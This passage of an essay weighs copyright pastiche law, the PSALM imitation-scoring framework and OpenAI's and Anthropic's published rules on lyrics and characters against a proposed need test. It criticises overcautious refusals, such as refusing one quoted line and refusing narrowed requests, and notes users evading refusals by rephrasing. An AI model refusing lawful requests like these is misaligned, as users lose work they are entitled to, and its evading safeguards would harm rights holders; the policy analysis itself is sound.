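The first objection is right about any single book. A new gardening guide takes sales from older guides, and nobody thinks its author owes their authors anything. Chhabria's answer depends on scale, so it is a claim about sales and needs figures to support it.

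Even if Chhabria is right, his argument does little to support a rule against requests that name an author. He expected Agatha Christie's readers to keep buying her books, and worried more that the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed. Chakrabarty and his co-authors doubt that famous authors are so safe. But someone who wants to flood a shop with detective stories doesn't have to name any author, and a model that refused only named imitations would still write them.

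### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

European law deals with imitation more directly, through its exception for pastiche. The Court of Justice defined the term on 14 April 2026 in *Pelham II*, the latest ruling in the dispute over the two-second Kraftwerk sample in the rap song "Nur mir". The quotation defence had failed after *Pelham I*. But a new German exception for caricature, parody and pastiche came into force on 7 June 2021, and a Hamburg court held that the song was lawful as a pastiche from that date.

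Kraftwerk's side appealed. The German Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court whether pastiche covers any artistic engagement with an earlier work, and whether the user must have intended a pastiche.

The court's press release, CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), says that pastiche isn't a catch-all for creative reuse. It covers a creation that:

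- evokes one or more existing works
- is noticeably different from them
- uses some of their characteristic protected elements, for example by sampling
- uses those elements for a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with the earlier works

A pastiche's dialogue with the earlier work can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. Concealed imitation and plagiarism don't qualify. The user's intention doesn't matter as long as someone familiar with the earlier work could recognise the result as a pastiche.

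"Nur mir" may qualify as pastiche because recognition is judged from the perspective of someone who already knows the Kraftwerk track. The quotation defence, which depended on what ordinary listeners would notice, failed. The Hamburg court found that the allusion is still recognisable even though the producers slowed the rhythm and shifted its metre. The Court of Justice left the final decision to the German judges.

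The court wanted a fair balance between rights holders and artists. FRA's *CJEU Case C-590/23 / Judgment* (2026) reproduces the passages where the court says that intellectual property is not an absolute right and that sampling is a form of artistic expression protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### Dialogue compared with need

In Rosati's summary of the ruling, a lawful pastiche is "justified by the purpose" of entering into a dialogue with an earlier work or its author. This test overlaps with a need test, because nobody can enter into a dialogue with Kraftwerk's rhythm by sampling somebody else's, just as nobody can parody a song without evoking it.

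But the availability of a substitute is irrelevant to the definition of pastiche. Pelham and Haas lost under the first German standard because they could have recreated the rhythm themselves, which wouldn't matter under this definition. The definition also requires only a noticeable difference, so it doesn't limit borrowing to the minimum. A need test starts from what the user is trying to achieve, whereas the pastiche test starts from how the finished work looks or sounds to someone who knows the source.

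The definition is also slightly circular, because it already counts open imitation of style as a form of dialogue. That makes "to imitate this work openly" a sufficient purpose. This purpose resembles "to have these lyrics", except that the result must differ noticeably from the source. *From Sampling to Generative AI* (Migliore, 2026) compares the structure of the test with transformative use in American law, which seems a closer match than necessity.

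Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* raises the concern that every parody now also counts as pastiche, which would make the parody exception redundant. But under *Deckmyn*, a parody doesn't have to be about the work it borrows from. A political satire that mocks only a politician can therefore be a parody without any dialogue with the well-known song it is set to, which suggests that not every parody is a pastiche.

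A pastiche may still fall outside the exception because of the harm it does. Under the three-step test in EU copyright law, exceptions apply only in certain special cases, and may not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. The court didn't mention this test in *Pelham II*, but Migliore expects it to become the main limit on AI pastiche, because large numbers of cheap images could replace work that people would otherwise commission. European law could then allow a single picture but prohibit a business that sells millions like it.

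### Studio Ghibli pictures

Andres Guadamuz argues on his blog, TechnoLlama, that the definition covers a substantial part of what image generators do. His examples include a llama in the style of Gustav Klimt and Superman in the style of Caspar David Friedrich. The llama probably doesn't need the exception, because Klimt died in 1918 and his paintings are out of copyright in Europe. Superman is the better example because the character is still protected. Guadamuz adds that because intention no longer matters, courts don't have to decide whether a machine can intend a tribute.

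In 2025, OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, and users quickly made pictures that closely evoked the films of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio. Migliore thinks such pictures could meet the court's definition.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a family picnic and asks for it in the studio's style. The result has the soft colours and rounded faces of the studio's films but copies no frame or character. If those features are only style, the picture uses no protected material and doesn't need an exception.

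If the user adds Totoro, the large furry spirit from one of the films, the picture uses protected expression and has to qualify as a pastiche. It evokes the film and looks noticeably different from it, and anyone who has seen the film will recognise Totoro. It is less clear whether Totoro at a picnic is in dialogue with the film or is just a picture of Totoro, and *Pelham II* gives national courts little help with that question.

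Guadamuz excludes near-copies of training images, which aren't a dialogue, and generic fantasy landscapes, which aren't in dialogue with any particular work. Migliore raises a harder case, in which the model draws on a film the user has never heard of and a fan might recognise a tribute that nobody intended. Migliore also reports that a European Parliament resolution earlier in 2026 called on the Commission to prevent infringing AI outputs while keeping lawful exceptions, including pastiche, available.

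### Measuring stylistic imitation

A company that wanted to restrict imitation would also need a way to detect it. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) introduces PSALM, a framework that scores texts against ideas from EU copyright law. A language model compares an output with a source and gives it one of five scores between 0 and 1. Six evaluators measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and fictional world. Four more check for parody, pastiche, quotation, and stock elements common in the genre.

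Necessity appears only in the quotation evaluator, as part of a question that also covers harm to the source's market and has one of the lower weights. The quotation and pastiche evaluators also cover whether the borrowing is proportionate, but this has a low weight for pastiche. In EU law, a quotation longer than its purpose requires falls outside the exception regardless of its other merits, whereas a weighted score can let those merits offset the excess length.

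The pastiche evaluator also follows Emiliou's opinion rather than the judgment. It checks for artistic skill and for a tribute without mockery. The court's definition doesn't mention skill, and it expressly includes critical engagement.

To test the framework, the researchers fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama on about 500 passages by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900, translated into English and modern Dutch. They chose some of the works as a "forget set" for the model to unlearn later. On these works, fine-tuning raised the English model's average style score from 0.18 to 1.00 and its score for characters, plot and other content from 0.21 to 0.99. The scores for possible defences barely changed.

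Scharrenberg and Sun treat this as stylistic appropriation that goes beyond literal copying. But the score for literal overlap also rose, from 0.05 to 1.00, so the model was mostly reciting the passages, and a recited passage has the same style as the original.

In the next stage, the researchers trained the model to unlearn the forget set, and it stopped producing exact copies. Other measures of word overlap fell to about 0.15 to 0.20, while the style scores fell only to about 0.25 to 0.35. This suggests that a model can keep some of an author's style after it stops reproducing the exact wording. How much it kept is hard to say, because the original model had received more abstract prompts than the later versions.

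PSALM tested its evaluators on examples its authors had written, and says that legal experts still need to check whether the scores match infringement in practice. The evaluators were least reliable on characters and pastiche. PSALM also compares only two texts, so a company can't use it to learn why the user wanted the second one.

### Characters

Unlike a style, a character can be protected in itself. A distinctive character stays protected in a new pose or a new story. Anyone can use a general type, such as a wise old wizard, but a detailed copy of one film's wizard may not be free to use. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), an American appeals court allowed a film to share stock figures, such as quarrelling fathers, with an earlier play. PSALM's character evaluator similarly gives the most weight to a character's particular traits, development and relationships, and very little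 to a role such as "mentor".

According to a Ukrainian news report (Syzov, 2026, *Midjourney*), Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in 2025, alleging that its models could generate characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, and Warner Bros. sued a few months later. Midjourney says fair use allows it to train on pictures of the characters. The studios' lead lawyer says they want to stop Midjourney from copying their films and television shows, not shut it down.

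The dispute is still at an early stage. In July 2026 Midjourney was seeking more information about the studios' own use of AI (Moon, 2026, *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*). The studios later opposed its attempt to narrow the case, arguing that they could still sue over intentional promotion of infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a protocol requiring Midjourney to copy the image and video data used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, 2026, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*).

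### Naming an artist, describing a manner, asking for a character

When a user names a living artist, whether the model needs to draw on that artist's work depends on the purpose of the request. A parody of a novelist has to draw on her work, and so does an exercise on how she builds her sentences. A user who just wants a sad story about a marriage may be using her name as shorthand for short sentences, little dialogue and an unreliable narrator. The model could offer those features without the name, and the story might be just as good.

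Refusing to use the name would do little to help the novelist, however. The story takes none of her protected expression, and one story read at home hardly competes with her books. It would make more sense for a model to test for harm more than need, by asking about the purpose when the conversation suggests that the writing might be sold in place of hers, such as a request for a whole series in her style with her name in the sales copy.

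A general description of a style raises no difficulty, because nobody owns short sentences or unreliable narrators. But a sufficiently detailed description can identify one author. Chakrabarty and his co-authors note that users can get around refusals by rephrasing. If a model refuses a request that names the author but writes the same story from a description, users will soon learn to leave out the name. The company could treat a description that fits only one living author as if it named that author, but the model would then have to guess whom the user meant, and some users won't be thinking of any particular author.

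The need test applies to characters as designed, because a character is protected material that can be avoided. For the parent who wants a cartoon character on a birthday banner, the character might score 0.95 and a newly invented dinosaur 0.50, because the child loves the character. Using the character then improves the result by 0.45, which is G on the sliding scale D + G ≥ H. Studios also license characters for party decorations, so the difference in purpose, D, is perhaps 0.10. The total of 0.55 is enough if the banner does no noticeable harm, but moderate harm requires 0.70.

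One home-made banner costs the studio a small sale at most. But American courts consider what would happen to the market if the same conduct became widespread, and the model would give the same answer to every parent who asked. By that measure the harm is at least moderate, so the model should offer the dinosaur instead. If a critic wants the same character for a cartoon that mocks the studio, the model should draw the character, because the dinosaur would be useless to the critic and the cartoon's purpose is very different from the studio's.

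## What current refusal policies test for

Anthropic's instructions to the model Claude Fable 5.1 describe a parent who wants a fast blue hedgehog on a son's birthday banner. In the answer Anthropic recommends, Claude recognises the character as Sonic, declines to draw him and draws a skateboarding axolotl instead.

A refusal policy is the set of written rules and training that determines which requests a model declines. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules about protected material, but neither company tells its model to find out whether the user needs the source.

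### OpenAI's rule on creators

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a long public document called the Model Spec. The first version included a rule headed "Respect creators and their rights", according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. The version of 27 October 2025 states the rule in one sentence and gives two examples (OpenAI, 2025). The sentence requires the model to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property while trying to be helpful. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to this rule.

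In one example, a user asks for the lyrics of a song that isn't in the public domain. In the approved answer, the assistant declines to provide "the full lyrics" and offers to analyze the song's themes. In the other example, a user links to a paywalled 2020 news article about COVID. The assistant declines to get around the paywall and asks what the user wants to know about that period.

It's hard to tell from the lyrics example which test OpenAI has in mind. The user asks for a whole copyrighted song and gives no reason, so a model applying a necessity test would refuse too. A harder example, such as a student who wants one line for an essay, would have been more informative. The word "full" suggests that the amount matters and that a single line might be acceptable, but a model trained on this example could just as easily learn to refuse all lyrics.

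*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, calls the two examples "importantly distinct" because most lyrics are freely available online. Its author found the words to the "Ghostbusters" theme in five seconds. Such easy access weakens the case for refusing, since a refusal keeps the lyrics from nobody, but it also weakens the user's claim to need the model. A licensed lyrics site also pays the publisher, which an unlicensed chatbot does not.

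The rule has root authority, the highest level in the Model Spec. Neither users nor the developers who build products on OpenAI's models can override it. For example, a school that builds a poetry tutor can't get whole poems for its pupils just by telling the model that they're allowed.

### Text the user pastes in

The Model Spec also has a "transformation exception", which lets the model translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode or reformat text that the user has put into the conversation, even if the model would normally have to withhold that text. OpenAI uses the word differently from the courts, which would not call fixing someone's punctuation transformative.

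OpenAI makes the exception because someone who already has a text gains little power to do harm when a model reworks it, and because many other tools can translate or check spelling. The model may use only what the user supplied, so it may not fill in missing parts or fetch the text from a title or link. For example, if a user pastes the first verse of a song, the model may translate it but may not supply the second verse.

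This is a harm test. Like a need test, it compares what happens with the model's help to what would happen without it, but it measures the effect on other people rather than on the user.

The exception probably covers a pasted poem, though it isn't entirely clear that it covers copyright at all. OpenAI writes that the exception overrides only the policies on restricted and sensitive content, and it prints the creators' rule under the heading "Restricted content", just before the rule on privacy. It also tells the model to assume that users have "the rights and permissions" to provide what they paste, which makes most sense if OpenAI was thinking about copyright. However, its examples of restricted content are dangerous information and personal data, which suggests that song lyrics are a separate matter and that the creators' rule still applies to pasted text.

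If the creators' rule falls under restricted content, it applies whatever the user's reason. OpenAI states that restricted content has no "good cause" exception, and that the model shouldn't supply new disallowed material even for research or analysis that seems legitimate. Under that policy, a Finnish reader could paste a page of an English novel and have it translated without explaining why. The model would refuse to supply a protected song in full to a musicologist who explained that she wanted to analyse its rhymes, even though the analysis requires that particular song.

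The condition applies only to material that the rule already disallows, and OpenAI hasn't defined which material that is. A quotation that the law permits doesn't obviously disrespect anyone's rights, so the student may not need a good cause for the single line.

### Asking about purpose

A need test would sometimes require the model to ask why the user wants a particular song. In its rules on illicit behaviour, OpenAI tells the model never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, and gives no sign of wanting to build one, the model should calculate the volume, and asking whether the user plans to build the bomb would violate the rule.

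OpenAI wrote this instruction for illicit requests, and asking for a parody isn't illicit. But a model that applied the instruction to every request could judge a user's need only from what the user chose to mention.

In the approved answers, the model asks about purpose after it refuses. In the answer about the COVID article, it asks what information the user is looking for. When a user wants a mayor's personal phone number, it declines and offers to suggest an official channel if the user explains the purpose of the call. In both cases the model looks for a substitute after refusing. Under a need test, it would look for a substitute first, and the lack of one would be a reason to help.

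### No lyrics, in whole or in part

Anthropic's published system prompt for its consumer apps, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (1 September 2026), tells Claude not to repeat the words of songs, poems, books or articles, "in whole or in part". The ban covers a chorus, the last lines of a song and a melody written out note by note. Claude may describe or analyse the work instead.

This rule sorts requests by the category of work and sets the permitted amount at zero, so it refuses even the smallest request. The student who wants one line by a living poet gets an analysis that doesn't quote the line, which is less helpful for an essay about its wording. Quotation law in the EU and the UK would allow the student to quote as much as the specific purpose requires.

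The main exception allows Claude to reproduce lyrics and poems first published before 1929, and Anthropic's examples include a Shakespeare sonnet and a Keats ode. The cutoff doesn't quite match copyright law. Works from 1929 and 1930 are already free to use in the United States. T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, published in 1922, passes Anthropic's test but is under copyright in Britain until the end of 2035 because Eliot died in 1965. As written, the exception also covers only lyrics and poems, so it leaves out the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which is surely an oversight.

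Claude has to rely on its own knowledge of a work's date "rather than the person's say-so", and decline if it is unsure. Anthropic is also wary of claims about authorship. Its ban covers lines that a person pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. OpenAI asks its model to assume that users have the rights to what they paste, so its policy would be better for a songwriter who wants help polishing a song she has already released.

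Once Claude has refused, it has to keep refusing narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation, presumably so that users can't wear it down. But a user who asks for a whole song, is refused, and then asks for just the line she is writing about has done what a need test would require. Under this prompt, she wouldn't have got the line even if she had asked for it first. If Anthropic ever allowed short quotations, the rule would cause more trouble, because it treats narrowing a request to what the purpose requires as an attempt to get around the refusal.

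### Limiting the number of words

A company that wanted to allow short quotations could set a word limit, such as 25 words, as a proxy for the amount of material used. Either a model or a simple filter can check the word count without information about the quotation's purpose.

A 25-word limit can be both too loose and too strict. It would let the model copy an entire haiku, but a critic who disputes a 60-word sentence in a translation needs to quote all of it. The value of the words matters too, which is why *The Nation* lost a copyright case over its use of about 300 words from Gerald Ford's memoirs.

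Users can also get around a limit on quotation length by asking more than once. For example, someone could collect a 300-word poem in 12 replies of 25 words each. To prevent this, the model would have to add up its quotations from the same work, and the total would reset whenever the user opened a new conversation. A ban on all quotation avoids this problem, but it also blocks every legitimate short quotation.

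Anthropic may have more detailed rules on quotation that it doesn't publish. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports asking Fable 5.1 about an instruction he couldn't find in the published prompt. According to the model's answer, other blocks of text follow the published part, including guidelines on web search and citation. A model's description of its own instructions isn't the best evidence, but guidelines on citing search results would be the natural place for a word limit, because Claude has other people's articles in its context when it cites them. Anthropic does disclose that it sometimes sends Claude an "ip_reminder" (presumably short for "intellectual property") during a conversation, triggered by a classifier or some other condition.

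### Drawings and stories

Anthropic's rule for pictures covers anything Claude draws with code. Claude may not reproduce a specific artwork, book cover, poster or logo, and may not draw a known character "at all". Changing the character's pose, colours, style or scene makes no difference because, according to the prompt, a character is protected on its own. The rule is therefore incompatible with a transformation test based on new content. It fairly reflects what copyright covers under American law, but omits exceptions such as parody.

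Claude must judge a request by "what the finished picture would add up to". A description that clearly identifies Sonic counts as naming him, so leaving out the name doesn't help the parent. Claude also may not swap in different details that still combine into the same recognisable figure, or explain how to make a drawing look more like the original.

Recognition is therefore a reason to refuse, whereas in EU law it helps make a pastiche lawful. A cartoonist who mocks a studio by drawing its mascot as a landlord needs to use that mascot and have readers recognise it. Anthropic's rule requires refusing both the cartoonist and the parent.

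The rule is more relaxed about style. If a user asks for the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, Claude should offer an original cover "in a similar spirit", with bold, hand-painted colours and a different creature. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 is stricter and declines requests for the style of a living artist. That is also a category rule, because it depends on whether the artist is alive.

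Anthropic lets Claude write stories about some fictional characters that it doesn't let Claude draw. Copyright doesn't explain this, because a character that is protected on its own is also protected in a story. Perhaps Anthropic thinks pictures do more harm, since people can print a drawing on a T-shirt that competes with licensed goods, while they have shared amateur stories about famous characters for decades. The studios that sued Midjourney were also complaining about pictures. Neither explanation considers what the user needs, and a child who loves Sonic may want a story about him as much as a banner with his picture on it.

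Willison entered the hedgehog request and got the same skateboarding axolotl, though he thought the drawing wasn't very good. He suspects that Anthropic hadn't worried about characters before because, unlike OpenAI and Google, it doesn't offer a dedicated image generator. He also suspects that Fable may now be good enough at drawing with code for characters to be a concern.

### The music publishers' lawsuit

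The section on lyrics was new in Fable 5.1. Willison, who keeps a history of Anthropic's published prompts, doubted that the timing was "a coincidence", because news had broken days earlier that two large music publishers were suing the company.

Thirty-five publishers, including Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music, sued Anthropic on 28 August 2026, according to CADE Project's *Music publishers sue Anthropic over use of copyrighted lyrics in AI training*. The publishers' *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) also names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a co-founder, Benjamin Mann, as defendants. The publishers accuse Anthropic of taking lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries and scraping licensed lyrics sites, according to Hong's *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (2026). They also allege that Claude reproduces their lyrics word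 for word, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic*.

Anthropic told Hong that it would defend itself "robustly" and that the publishers' lawyers were recycling allegations from earlier cases. Hong counted this as the fifth music copyright suit against the company.

Willison's inference is plausible because the new rule deals with exactly the outputs the publishers complain about, but the timing may be a coincidence. The publishers filed on a Friday, and the prompt is dated the following Tuesday. The section addresses specific tricks, such as pasting in a song line by line, and seems to draw on watching users for longer than those four days. It also covers cartoon characters, which have nothing to do with music publishers. Litigation in general probably did influence the rule, since Anthropic had been fighting over lyrics since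 2023 and was already under a court order about its guardrails.

### The six requests under both policies

The table applies the wording of the companies' published policies to the six requests. A model may not always follow those policies.

| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Claude Fable 5.1's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full lyrics, no reason given | Refuse | Refuse |
| One line by a living poet | Unclear, but only "full" lyrics are expressly refused | Refuse, and offer an analysis |
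| Parody of a song | No specific rule | Allow new words, but none of the original lyrics |
| Political satire set to the same song | No specific rule | May refuse because it involves a real politician |
| Banner with a described character | No specific rule | Refuse, and draw something else |
| Story in a living novelist's manner | No specific rule | Allow, if it copies no passages |

Anthropic's answer about the satire depends on the politician, not the song, because a separate instruction tells Claude to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. If the target were an invented senator, Claude would treat the satirist and the parodist the same way, although only the parodist needs that particular song. The parodist is also worse off than under *Campbell*, which let 2 Live Crew keep the original's opening line.

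OpenAI's one-sentence rule doesn't settle most of the cases in the table. Its published wording allows the models to apply the law's own exceptions, including those that take need into account, because respecting someone's intellectual property rights doesn't require treating those rights as broader than they are. The wording also allows the models to refuse anything that resembles the lyrics example.

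### Why a company might prefer categories

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sort requests by the kind of work and how much of it is requested, and Anthropic also considers the work's date. These are facts about the source, whereas a need test depends on facts about the user, which are harder for a model to obtain. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use", or what safeguards exist elsewhere. An explicit rule also replaces many separate judgements, so similar requests get similar, predictable answers.

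Legal exposure is another reason. The Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its aims, and the Munich court has held the company liable for lyrics that ChatGPT produced. The publishers in the American lawsuit want up to $150,000 for each song that Anthropic infringed wilfully.

The two kinds of mistake cost the company very different amounts. Let p be the probability that an answer would infringe, c the company's loss when it refuses a lawful request, and L its expected loss when it gives an infringing answer. Answering is the cheaper choice only if

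p < c / (c + L).

American statutory damages are counted per song, not per answer, with a maximum of $150,000, and most infringing answers never reach a court. Suppose that one infringing answer in a thousand cost the company $150,000, so that L was $150, and that refusing a lawful request cost it $1 in annoyed customers. The company should then answer only when the chance of infringement is below 1 in 151, which means the model would have to be more than 99% sure that the answer was lawful. Under the far too pessimistic assumption that every infringing answer cost $150,000, the limit would be about 1 in 150,000.

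A model can be that sure that Keats wrote his odes before 1929, but rarely that a stranger who mentions an essay is writing one. This makes the date rule attractive to a company, even though the date is slightly wrong. But the calculation counts only the company's losses, so it includes the harm to a student's essay only as a dollar of annoyance.

Compliance with category rules is also easier to check. A tester can count the protected lyrics in a thousand answers, and a judge can do the same to see whether Anthropic is keeping to its court order. Checking compliance with a need test would mean deciding, for each answer, what the user was trying to achieve and whether something else would have been adequate.

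Current refusal policies aren't always as predictable as they look. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had several AI models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. In one example, a user wanted to rework a great-grandmother's account so that friends could relate to it. Claude 4 Sonnet applied the exception for user-supplied text, but the evaluators disagreed about whether its answer complied. It is much harder to judge whether a user needs a text than whether the user supplied it, so a need test would probably produce more disagreement unless it came with a good set of examples.

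OpenAI does ask models to use judgement when they act on a user's behalf, such as by changing files. It gives them a list of considerations to balance, including keeping their actions proportionate to the objective. A need test requires similar reasoning. When a model works on someone's files, the user has usually just stated the objective, and any damage falls mainly on that user. But when a user asks for a song, the model may have to infer the objective, and the loss falls on someone outside the conversation.

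## The case for and against a need-based policy

The person outside the conversation is usually an author, and the argument for a need test starts with what other people owe that author. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Authors have a claim that gives other people a reason not to use their work without permission.
2. Some purposes are important enough to override that reason.
3. A purpose overrides it only if the purpose requires the work.
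4. A model can judge well enough whether a purpose requires a work.
5. So a model should use protected material only when the user's purpose needs it.

The conclusion sets a minimum requirement and does not make need sufficient to justify use, so a company can accept the whole argument and still refuse to give the full text of a novel published last week to someone who needs it.

Premise 1 matters more than it seems to. *Justification as Excuse Plus* (2025), a paper on criminal law, points out that an act needs a justification only if there is some reason not to do it. If an author has no claim against a use, the user has nothing to justify, and the model should not ask about need.

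### What an author can claim

Theorists disagree about why authors have a claim at all, and their answers support a need test to very different degrees.

The usual American justification for copyright is that it pays people to write. Lord Macaulay called it "a tax on readers" that gives "a bounty to writers", in a line quoted by the legal scholar Wendy Gordon in *Fair Use Markets* (2012). Menell and Mtima (2024), in *Exploring the Economic, Social, and Moral Justice Ramifications of the Warhol Decision*, quote a congressional report on the 1909 Copyright Act. According to the report, Congress was to weigh how much a new right would stimulate authors against how much the monopoly would harm the public. On this account, the strength of an author's claim depends on its effect on future writing. An author therefore has a strong claim against someone who wants a newly published novel for free,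 but almost none against someone who wants four lines for a condolence card.

A second answer is that authors deserve a reward for their labour. This idea also has a place in American law. Menell and Mtima note that the Register of Copyrights wrote in 1961 that a secondary purpose of copyright is to give authors "the reward due them". A deserved reward doesn't depend on whether copying discourages anyone, so the poet may be owed something even for the condolence card. But the labour account is an awkward basis for a need test, because it implies that a critic who badly needs a poem should still pay the poet, just as a customer who badly needs bread still has to pay the baker.

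John Locke, whose theory of property inspired this account, required people who claim something through their labour to leave "enough, and as good" for others. An author who forbids all use of a work that has no substitute arguably violates this requirement. Need therefore matters under this account, but only for works that people can't do without.

Abraham Drassinower, a law professor in Toronto, offers a third answer in *Taking User Rights Seriously* (2005). He argues that infringement is wrong because the infringer takes the author's place, not because copying is wrong in itself. An author is someone speaking to the public, and an infringer makes her speak without her consent. But she is one speaker among many, so her right can't extend to stopping others from answering her. A critic who quotes a poem to respond to it is speaking for himself and doesn't wrong the poet.

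Drassinower draws on *CCH v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), in which legal publishers objected to photocopies that a law library made for its patrons. The Supreme Court of Canada called fair dealing, the Canadian counterpart of fair use, a "user's right". It also listed "alternatives to the dealing" among the factors that determine fairness. Drassinower reads the factors together as a need test, under which a person may copy only what is "reasonably necessary" to their own authorship.

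This is the best support for a need test, although it makes part of the numbered argument redundant. If a parodist does not wrong the songwriter, the parodist has no objection to override, so premises 2 and 3 apply only to other users.

The speech account has gaps, though. McDonagh (2016), in *Two questions for Professor Drassinower*, objects that the theory rests on written texts and that Drassinower's later book, *What's Wrong with Copying?*, hardly mentions music. It's unclear what someone says through a rhythm, or who is speaking when a theatre company performs Beckett with a cast he would have rejected. The theory covers song lyrics because they are words, but it offers much less guidance on a tune or a cartoon character.

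Tushnet's *Notre Dame Roundtable, What's Wrong with Copying?* (2015) records a discussion of the book held that year. Gordon suggested that a label saying "this is not authorized" might solve much of the problem, and another participant replied that she would still be irked. If Gordon is right, a chatbot could recite a whole song with a disclaimer without compelling anyone's speech. Pamela Samuelson asked about transfers, since authors often sell their copyrights. Drassinower answered that they are selling their speech. That answer is plausible for a novel but strained for a character that a studio's employees have redrawn for decades.

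The theory also treats a user and a model's developer differently. In McDonagh's summary, copying for personal use, such as typing out a lyric to keep, can't infringe because it isn't publication. But a company whose model supplies that lyric to everyone who asks looks much more like a publisher.

All three accounts lead to the same conclusion about last week's novel, but they differ on small, harmless uses, where premise 1 is weakest. On the incentive account, the poet has no complaint about the condolence card, so a need test would require a justification where none is needed. A defender could reply that the model gives the same answer to everyone who asks, and that many harmless uses may add up to a harmful one. That is true of birthday banners, which studios sell, but doubtful for condolence cards, since a million cards with four lines each might lead to more sales of the poet's books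 than they prevent. A sensible policy would allow short extracts that do the author no harm, whether or not the user needs them.

### Purposes that outweigh the claim

Criticism is the easiest example of a purpose that can override an author's claim. In *Copyright Norms and the Problem of Private Censorship* (2005), Gordon points out that critics often have to reproduce part of their target to show the audience its flaw. The owner has every reason to refuse. Disney used copyright to stop an underground comic that mocked Mickey Mouse and the suburban life he stood for, and it probably wouldn't have allowed the comic at any price.

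However, Premise 2 seems to require ranking purposes, and a company that ranks criticism above worship, or worship above a birthday celebration, will probably annoy many people. Gordon notes that American judges have a similar difficulty, because they think free speech requires them to be neutral about the value of what people say.

Her work on markets offers a way around this. In *The 'Why' of Markets* (2007), she asks whether people should have to buy permission for a given kind of use at all and, if so, whether the particular market works. Nobody should have to buy the freedom to criticise, but a user who wants a cartoon character on a birthday banner is asking for something that people ordinarily buy. The company still has to judge whether asking the owner is a sensible way to settle the matter, but that is a narrower judgement than whether satire is worthier than a birthday decoration.

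The two questions correspond to a distinction Gordon drew in *Excuse and Justification in the Law of Fair Use* (2003). An act is justified "if we would not object to its being emulated". It is excused if we would rather nobody emulated it, but have some reason apart from its merits to let this person off. Green quotes this definition in *Gulliver's Trials* (2007) and gives self-defence as the standard criminal example of justification and insanity as that of excuse. In copyright, a parody that the owner would never license is justified. Someone who copies because tracing the owner would cost more than the licence is excused, but loses the excuse if a cheap licensing service opens.

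A company writing a policy should care about the distinction between justified and excused acts for two reasons. First, if a model grants one user's request, the next user with the same request gets the same answer. Second, Green reports that in criminal law, other people may lawfully help with a justified act but not with one that is merely excused, and a model is always in the position of helping someone else.

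A teacher who needs six lines of a poem for tomorrow morning and can't find out who controls it may be excused for using them without permission. But as Gordon observes, a transaction cost that is low for a company like Google can be an immense barrier to ordinary users. The company behind the model could license poems in bulk, so the teacher's excuse doesn't automatically extend to it. If she plans to discuss how the lines work, however, she has at least part of a justification, which can also apply to the model's use.

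The old common law went further and took property from some of the people it excused. Someone who killed by misadventure escaped punishment but forfeited his goods, whereas a hangman who killed on the court's orders kept his. A company could adopt a much milder version by paying into a fund for authors when its model helps with excused uses, but not when it helps with parodies and reviews.

Rights holders will say that licences now exist for almost everything, so hardly anyone has an excuse for going without one. Lunney reads *Warhol* as saying roughly that a court should tend to find infringement where the owner has already licensed the precise use and a licence is very likely to succeed. That seems right for party decorations. But the fact that people buy licences is poor evidence that they should have to. Gordon discusses a feedback loop that James Gibson identified, in which cautious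 users buy licences they don't need, courts notice a market, and fair use shrinks for the next user. AI companies facing lawsuits over lyrics have good reason to be cautious, and if one of them signs a licence to quote two lines, that licence could later count against a student who quotes two lines without one.

### Homage, collage and satire

Premise 3 is the distinctive part of the argument and the easiest to attack. The case for it is fairness to both sides. If a user could do as well without the work, using it imposes a loss on the author for almost no benefit to the user.

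Bartholomew and Tehranian (2013), in *An Intersystemic View of Intellectual Property and Free Speech*, object to a necessity test on free-expression grounds. They argue that American courts have reduced fair use to such a test, under which an artist loses whenever a judge can imagine another way of making the same point, as a judge nearly always can.

Bartholomew and Tehranian's main example is *Henley v. DeVore* (2010). Charles DeVore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, posted two campaign videos set to karaoke versions of Don Henley's songs. One changed "All She Wants to Do Is Dance" to "All She Wants to Do Is Tax". The court found that DeVore had "innumerable alternatives" for mocking his opponent, such as writing his own music, and said the case for fair use wasn't close. The other video changed "The Boys of Summer" to "The Hope of November" and partly made fun of Henley as a supporter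 of Barack Obama. DeVore also lost on that video, because he took far more than he needed to bring Henley to mind. Bartholomew and Tehranian, one of whom was a lawyer in the case, complain that the court gave little weight to the fact that both videos were political speech. They aren't neutral, but their description of the court's reasoning is fair.

American law doesn't always require the use of protected material to be necessary. The right of publicity lets people control commercial use of their names and likenesses. When the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter sued over two half-worm comic-book villains called the Autumn brothers, the California Supreme Court called the difference between parody and satire "irrelevant" and considered only whether the comic had transformed the musicians' likenesses enough.

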